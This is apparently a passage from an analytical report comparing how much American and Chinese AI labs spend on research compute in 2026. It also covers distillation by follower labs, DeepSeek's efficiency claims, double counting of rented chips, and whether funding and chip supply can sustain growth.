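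Doubling the whole $312 million to adjust for China's lower prices would be a mistake, because $183 million of it is what Z.ai spent on research compute. Nvidia prices its chips for a world market, so Chinese buyers get no discount for lower local prices. Chinese chips are priced in yuan, but Goldman's estimate already reflects their cost. Even for wages, the adjustment can be too large, since the best researchers can take jobs abroad.

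### What followers save

A follower can spend less on research than a leader because the leader has already paid to find out what works. Denain and Wu write that ideas spread through papers and rumours, that researchers can study how a rival's model behaves to work out how its developer built it, and that sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible.

A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. This saves on post-training in particular, because the better model supplies examples that the follower would otherwise have to produce itself. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

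The shares of research compute that labs spend on final runs give a rough idea of how much a lab could save by following. For every $100 million of final training runs, a lab with OpenAI's 2024 share would spend about $1.04 billion on research compute in total, compared with $810 million at Z.ai's share and $440 million at MiniMax's. If MiniMax's lower figure comes from following, following cuts the total by more than half. That would roughly offset the extra cost of Chinese chips at the low end of Goldman's range, but not at the high end. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question, and Z.ai, also a follower, saves much less.

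Leading AI companies can make it more expensive for rivals to follow them. One source told Reuters that Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic and OpenAI got better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such blocking to slow updates to existing models first. He expects the limits on rented chips to do more harm to the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

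### Did DeepSeek match the Americans with a twentieth of the computing?

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors about getting comparable results with a twentieth of the Americans' computing, but he also said his lab was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, according to the Portuguese newspaper Dinheiro Vivo. Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to make his lab sound efficient but not to exaggerate how far behind it was.

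The two statements can both be true if DeepSeek matched what the American labs had achieved a year or more earlier. If he was comparing DeepSeek's computing with what those labs had in May 2026, the comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, because the labs had far less computing when they reached its level. OpenAI's computing grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. If the other labs' computing grew as fast, DeepSeek was using between a fifth and a half as much as they had 12 to 18 months earlier.

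Liang's count of about 20,000 H-series chips suggests the other reading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 390,000 H100-equivalents in December 2024, about 17 months before he spoke. That is about twenty times as many, though the match may be a coincidence, and OpenAI's chips were also serving ChatGPT's users. If Liang did mean the earlier date, DeepSeek's saving was real and much larger than MiniMax's figures suggest. It probably came partly from better engineering and partly from a year or more of other labs' discoveries.

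A lab could not lead with a twentieth of the budget. DeepSeek wants to cut its lag behind American labs to between three and six months. As it catches up, it will have less time to learn from each American advance and will have to pay for more of the experiments on its own.

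## How do companies and countries compare on one footing?

American companies are spending about $70 billion on research compute in 2026, and Chinese companies about $8 billion. The ratio is roughly nine to one, but it could be as low as four to one or well above twenty to one, because few of the companies publish what they spend on research compute.

The estimates of research compute below count the cost of using the chips for one year, so that renters and owners can be compared. That cost is the rent for renters and about $1 per H100-equivalent hour for owners, slightly more than Epoch AI thinks Google pays. Conversions from yuan use a rate of 6.7 to the dollar.

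### Three worked examples

#### Anthropic

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracts the cost of serving customers and the most that free users could have cost:

> $8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion, or about $12 billion a year

Final training runs took 10% of research compute at OpenAI and 23% at MiniMax. At those shares, Anthropic would spend $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion a year on final runs.

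This estimate is rough. The shares come from other companies in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic may work differently. The $5.93 billion includes computing that Anthropic's staff used for ordinary office work. The result also covers all the models Anthropic finished in a year, so it can't be compared with the $490 million estimated for Grok 4's single training run.

Doubling the first-half figure also understates current annual spending. At the third quarter's rate, research compute costs about $26 billion a year, and final runs would cost $2.5 billion to $5.9 billion.

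Anthropic generated $6.6 billion of operating cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. About $3.9 billion of that came in the first half, which leaves $2.7 billion for the third quarter. Adding back $6.5 billion of research compute gives $9.2 billion for the quarter, or $37 billion a year. But Anthropic's cash balance barely rose in the quarter, so most of the $2.7 billion must have gone on equipment or other uses. Excluding the $2.7 billion lowers the annual figure to about $26 billion. Adding a quarter of Anthropic's $250 billion in cash, or $62 billion, to each annual figure gives a total of $90 billion to $100 billion.

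Anthropic raised about $183 billion from share sales in May and November 2026. Raising as much again with bonds alone would be hard. According to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), Blackstone, one of the investment firms behind Anthropic's chip leases, expects rating agencies to place the company just below investment grade, which would mean paying higher interest.

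#### Alphabet

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that number tripled steadily during 2026, as the world's stock did in 2025, it averaged about 1.8 times its starting level. Tripling is plausible. Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, though some of those chips are for Anthropic. Suppose half of DeepMind's computing goes to research:

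> 1.58 million × 1.8 × 50% × 8,760 hours × $1 = about $13 billion a year

Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind's chips widens this estimate to between $8 billion and $20 billion. Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, which was running at $22 billion a year in early 2026, provides a check. If half of that paid for computing, the cost was $11 billion, which is within that range.

Alphabet may nevertheless be paying up to $46 billion upfront this year for DeepMind's research chips, and this larger amount is the one to compare with the group's cash. Alphabet's business and savings could supply $235 billion a year, or $135 billion after paying for the chips that serve cloud customers. If we instead subtract all the capex that isn't for DeepMind ($108 billion) and DeepMind's own inference ($46 billion) from the $235 billion, about $80 billion is left.

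Alphabet could perhaps raise $160 billion from outside the company in a good year. Its debt rose by $74 billion in the year to June 2026, and it has announced a separate $85 billion fundraising.

#### DeepSeek

The 20,000 or so chips that DeepSeek's founder reported in May 2026 would cost about $350 million a year to rent. Serving paying customers takes about $85 million of that, judging by a revenue run rate of $0.5 billion and a gross margin of 83%. That leaves about $0.3 billion for research, or $0.6 billion if DeepSeek's chips cost twice as much, as large blocks of new ones do. The cost of serving free users, which isn't public, would lower both figures. If final training runs take 10% to 23% of research spending, they would cost $25 million to $140 million a year.

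DeepSeek's two funding rounds came to $23 billion. Taking a quarter of that, adding profit from sales and subtracting salaries, assumed to be similar to Z.ai's, gives about $6 billion a year. Company records show who joined the second round but not how much they have paid. If only half the money has arrived, the annual figure is about $4 billion.

DeepSeek can therefore afford at least six times the research compute it appears to use. The evidence for both amounts is weak, but the gap is too large for ordinary errors to explain. The gap also fits the founder's complaint that he could not find enough chips.

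### Ten companies in one table

The table applies similar steps to seven more companies. Grade A means a figure comes mostly from a company's accounts or announcements, B means it comes from a mixture of company figures and outside estimates, and C means it comes from leaks, press reports or assumptions.

| US$ billion a year | Research compute, 2026 | Own cash could pay | Outside money could add |
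|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 12–26 (B) | 90–100 (B) | 90–180 (A) |
| OpenAI | 25–33 (C) | 0–3 (C) | 60–120 (C) |
| Alphabet | 8–20 (B) | 80–135 (B) | 80–160 (B) |
| Meta | 5–13 (C) | 50–85 (B) | 30–65 (C) |
| SpaceX | 4–7 (C) | 20–50 (C) | 45–85 (B) |
| ByteDance | 1–5 (C) | unknown | 15–30 (C) |
| Tencent | 1–3 (C) | 20–35 (B) | 15–30 (C) |
| Alibaba | 1–3 (C) | 0–10 (B) | 5–10 (B) |
| DeepSeek | 0.3–0.6 (C) | 4–6 (C) | 12–23 (C) |
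| Mistral | 0.2–0.6 (C) | 0.5–1 (C) | 1.8–3.5 (A) |

The upper end for outside money is roughly what each company raised or arranged in its best recent year, and the lower end is half of that, though a lab might get nothing in a real slump. Meta and Tencent are exceptions. Meta's upper end is one-fifth of the net $163 billion that the five big American groups raised from debt in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group, doubled to cover a full year. Tencent's upper end is the size of ByteDance's September loan.

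OpenAI's range for research compute is half to two-thirds of its $50 billion computing budget, the share assumed to go to research. Its own-cash figure is low because its business loses money even before it pays for research.

Nobody outside the Chinese groups has counted their labs' chips, so estimates for them start from capital expenditure. The investment firm Capital Group, cited by The Bamboo Works, puts capital expenditure by China's major technology companies at $57 billion in 2025 and $118 billion in 2026. All of the 2025 purchases and, on average, half of the 2026 purchases were in use during 2026. Spread over five years, they cost $23 billion a year. If the labs get half of that, and half of the labs' share goes to research, the groups together spend about $6 billion a year on research. The same method gives $9 billion for Alphabet instead of $13 billion, so it may be too low for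 the Chinese groups too. It also leaves out chips they rent abroad.

The own-cash figures for Tencent and Alibaba exclude their savings. ByteDance's is blank because an estimate based on its advertising revenue would not account for its costs. SpaceX's figure depends on how much of the money from its June share sale it still has.

### Adding up by country

The American total for research compute is about $70 billion. OpenAI accounts for $25 billion, Anthropic for about $19 billion, Alphabet for $13 billion, Meta for $8 billion and SpaceX for about $5 billion. Anthropic's figure is for calendar 2026 and assumes that the fourth quarter matches the third. China's total is about $8 billion, with $6 billion from the groups and roughly $2 billion from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot. Labs elsewhere probably spend about $1 billion combined.

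The gap between American and Chinese companies looks smaller in their own cash than in research compute, at about five to one compared with nine to one. The five American companies could pay a total of $240 billion to $370 billion a year. Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek could pay $24 billion to $51 billion, and if ByteDance can pay as much as Tencent, the Chinese total is $44 billion to $86 billion. Chinese companies seem to be using a smaller share of what they could afford, as one would expect if chips limited them more than money did. The comparison depends heavily on the guess about ByteDance.

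Adding up the column for outside money doesn't give a national total. The companies would be asking many of the same investors and lenders, so they could not all reach the upper end in the same year. Some of them also fund each other. If Alphabet puts $10 billion into Anthropic, that money counts as both Alphabet's own cash and Anthropic's outside money.

#### Counting the tenant and the landlord

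Microsoft and Amazon are not in the table because they contribute to frontier training mainly by renting out chips, and the labs' figures already include that rent.

Adding AI developers' spending on computing to cloud companies' capex would count some money twice. Anthropic, for example, owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $16 billion a year, for the use of Google's chips. Alphabet buys those chips with its capex, and Anthropic's rent pays Alphabet back. Capital Group estimates American capex in 2026 at $791 billion. Adding the roughly $90 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing would give $881 billion, but most of that $90 billion is rent for chips that Alphabet and other cloud companies have bought or are buying.

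A chain of rentals can make the error larger. Google rents chips from SpaceX while renting its own to Anthropic, so one extra chip at Anthropic may appear as capex at SpaceX, rent at Google and rent again at Anthropic.

A comparison can avoid double counting by counting spending only under the lab that uses the chips, or the chips only under their owner. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) lists each Nvidia chip under its owner or operator and leaves out tenants.

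Some computing is still hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for. Epoch AI thinks counting these chips could increase OpenAI's computing by up to 25%, but leaves them out partly because OpenAI may be unable to move them to research. When cloud companies resell Claude, Anthropic does pay for the chips, so they count as Anthropic's.

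#### Adjusting for the price of computing

Chinese chips cost two to four times as much as imports for the same computing. If Chinese companies spend half of their $8 billion on Chinese chips, they get as much computing in total as $5 billion to $6 billion would buy at import prices. The gap with the United States then widens from 9-to-1 to between 12-to-1 and 14-to-1.

But the American total needs adjusting too, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent computing at prices that include the owner's profit. At $1.50 to $2 an hour, their $44 billion rents 2.5 to 3.3 million H100-equivalents for a year. The $26 billion that the American groups spend pays for almost 3 million at an owner's cost of $1 an hour. China's $8 billion pays for 0.6 to 0.7 million if its imported chips also cost $1 an hour and its domestic chips cost $2 to $4. On these figures, the United States has 8 to 11 times as much research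 computing as China, so the two adjustments nearly cancel out.

### Why simpler measures disagree

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Model revenue, annual rate, 2026 | $105 billion | $10.7 billion | 10 |
| Research compute, 2026 | about $70 billion | about $8 billion | 9 |
| Technology companies' capex, 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 7 |
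| Share of installed AI computing | over 70% | under 30% | above 2 |

The private investment figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by The Bamboo Works, show the widest gap between the United States and China because they mostly count money that investors put into private companies. They exclude any advertising revenue that Tencent spends on its Hunyuan models, for example. Groups like Tencent fund much of China's frontier work, while OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money from investors. The figures also largely exclude state funds and bank loans, which matter more in China.

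Private investment also changes quickly. In 2025 DeepSeek had not yet taken any outside money, but its second funding round in 2026, reportedly $15.7 billion, was larger than all of China's private AI investment the year before. Companies may not have spent the money they raised. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held cash equal to more than 90% of all the money it had ever raised.

The revenue gap is largely due to lower prices in China. At typical Chinese prices per task, a lab could do as much work as Anthropic and earn less than a quarter as much. Usage in China is large, reaching 140 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to official figures cited by 虎嗅网. The $10.7 billion for China also leaves out most of what people do with free Chinese models on their own computers. The $105 billion for the United States covers only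 OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true revenue gap is wider than ten to one.

Revenue can also change so quickly that a comparison is out of date within months. Z.ai's run rate rose twentyfold between January and August 2026, to $1.6 billion, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026), which also draws on Rhodium.

Capex shows a narrower gap partly because it includes spending on much besides frontier models. Estimates of the gap also depend on which companies they cover. Moody's expects leading Chinese companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion in 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and six American companies to spend more than $785 billion, about five times as much. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026) reports a forecast that Chinese companies will invest less than a tenth as much in data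 centres as American companies.

The Hindustan Times article attributes the gap mainly to a lack of chips to buy, and suggests that Alibaba may be unable to spend the $53 billion it planned for 2026 to 2028. Alibaba's later results make a shortfall unlikely, since it spent about $17.6 billion, a third of the three-year total, in two quarters of 2026. The spending figures don't show whether that money bought chips as good as the ones Alibaba wanted.

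Installed chips give only a lower limit on the gap between the United States and China. More than 70% of the world's AI computing is in the United States, according to Epoch AI estimates in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). That is more than twice China's share if China has all the rest, and about five times if China has half the rest. But a chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it, because Chinese companies have rented many chips in Southeast Asia and customers around the world rent chips in American data centres. The stock of chips also reflects several years of purchases, so it changes slowly when one country's spending jumps.

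None of these ratios predicts how good the models are. As of March 2026, the Stanford index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

### How long can funding keep up?

#### A forecast that money would run out

In 2025, fundraising trends suggested that the labs might soon need more money than their investors had. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extrapolated the growth in the total each lab had raised. If that growth continued, by July 2027 OpenAI would have raised about $280 billion, Anthropic $270 billion and xAI $230 billion, together more than 60% of the $1.2 trillion that American venture capital funds managed. By 2033, the same trends would require more than all the wealth in the world.

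Anthropic had raised about $259 billion by November 2026, so it almost reached its projected total eight months early. The predicted shortage did not follow, because much of the money came from suppliers and the stock market instead of venture capital funds. Heninger had also assumed that labs spend most of what they raise, but Anthropic's customers came to pay most of its bills. In 2025, Anthropic's base case was revenue of $12 billion in 2027, but its revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

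#### Room to grow within the world's chip supply

Epoch AI sees a different limit, the world's total stock of AI computing. In 2025, that stock roughly tripled, while OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold and Anthropic's probably grew faster. The two labs could outgrow the world because their share was small. Together they had 15% to 20% of the computing in use at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's triples, their share will rise by a third annually, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five.

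Once frontier training runs use nearly all of the world's AI computing power, they can grow only as fast as that supply. For the supply to quadruple each year, investment in AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even as chips improve. Epoch AI assumes this investment will be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks it could then grow that fast only if AI sharply speeds up growth across the whole economy.

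The five-year illustration assumes that the world's supply of computing keeps tripling each year. Going from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of last year to 60 million at the end of 2026 means adding 40 million this year. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, as Epoch AI assumes, tripling the supply again in 2027 would take 2.3 times as much investment as this year. Analysts expect investment to grow by closer to 40%. The table shows what share OpenAI and Anthropic would need if they kept quadrupling.

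| World investment in 2027 and 2028 | Growth in world computing, 2027 | Labs' share needed, end of 2027 | Labs' share needed, end of 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat | 1.9-fold | 57% | over 100% |
| Grows 40% a year | 2.2-fold | 48% | 96% |
| Grows enough to keep tripling supply | 3-fold | 36% | 47% |

With 40% growth in investment, the labs would need nearly all the world's AI computing by the end of 2028. That would leave almost nothing for Google's and Meta's labs, Chinese companies or recommender systems, so the labs' growth would have to slow earlier, probably during 2028. Starting from 15% instead of 20% would delay this by only a few months.

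#### A flat year and a year of tripled revenue

Flat spending affects those who own chips and those who rent them differently. If the world invests as much in 2027 as in 2026, its stock of computing still almost doubles, because last year's chips keep working. A lab that rents computing on a flat budget gets only about 30% more of it, because it must keep paying for the chips it already uses.

If computing prices fell 23% (the same 30% improvement), Anthropic and OpenAI would have to raise their combined computing bill from $90 billion a year to about $277 billion to quadruple their computing. Their revenue in October 2026 was running at about $131 billion a year: $81 billion at Anthropic and close to $50 billion at OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). If revenue and fundraising both stalled, the labs would be at least $146 billion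 short before paying any staff. Anthropic has the cash to cover its part for a year or two, but OpenAI doesn't appear to. In such a year, money would limit the labs' computing before the supply of chips did.

If revenue tripled instead, the two labs would take in $393 billion a year. That would cover the $277 billion bill and their other costs, even if those tripled from about $35 billion to $105 billion. OpenAI on its own would still lose money, since its computing would cost slightly more than its revenue. But together the labs could pay for the chips, and the number of chips available would limit them instead.

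*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate more than tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's grew faster. Tripling in a year would take growth of 32% a quarter, less than Anthropic managed in its slow third quarter. But Anthropic seems to expect slower growth. PYMNTS reports that its revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, and tripling would already take it to $243 billion in 2027.

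#### Whether the landlords can borrow enough

Even if customers pay the rent on chips, someone has to buy the chips first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing, and cites nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's computing. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

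The largest piece is the $34.5 billion chip-leasing deal that Broadcom backs. Its support doesn't cover $4.5 billion of this. Investors lent that part at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest, and are repaid last if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion, with similar backing from Google, paid for five data centres.

These deals are good evidence that lenders will wait for a lab's future revenue when a stronger company shares the risk, but weaker evidence that they would do so for a lab alone, since Broadcom supported all but 13% of the chip debt. The partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts of computing for several labs by the end of 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost at least $760 billion, fifteen times what investors have lent so far for Anthropic's chips and data centres.
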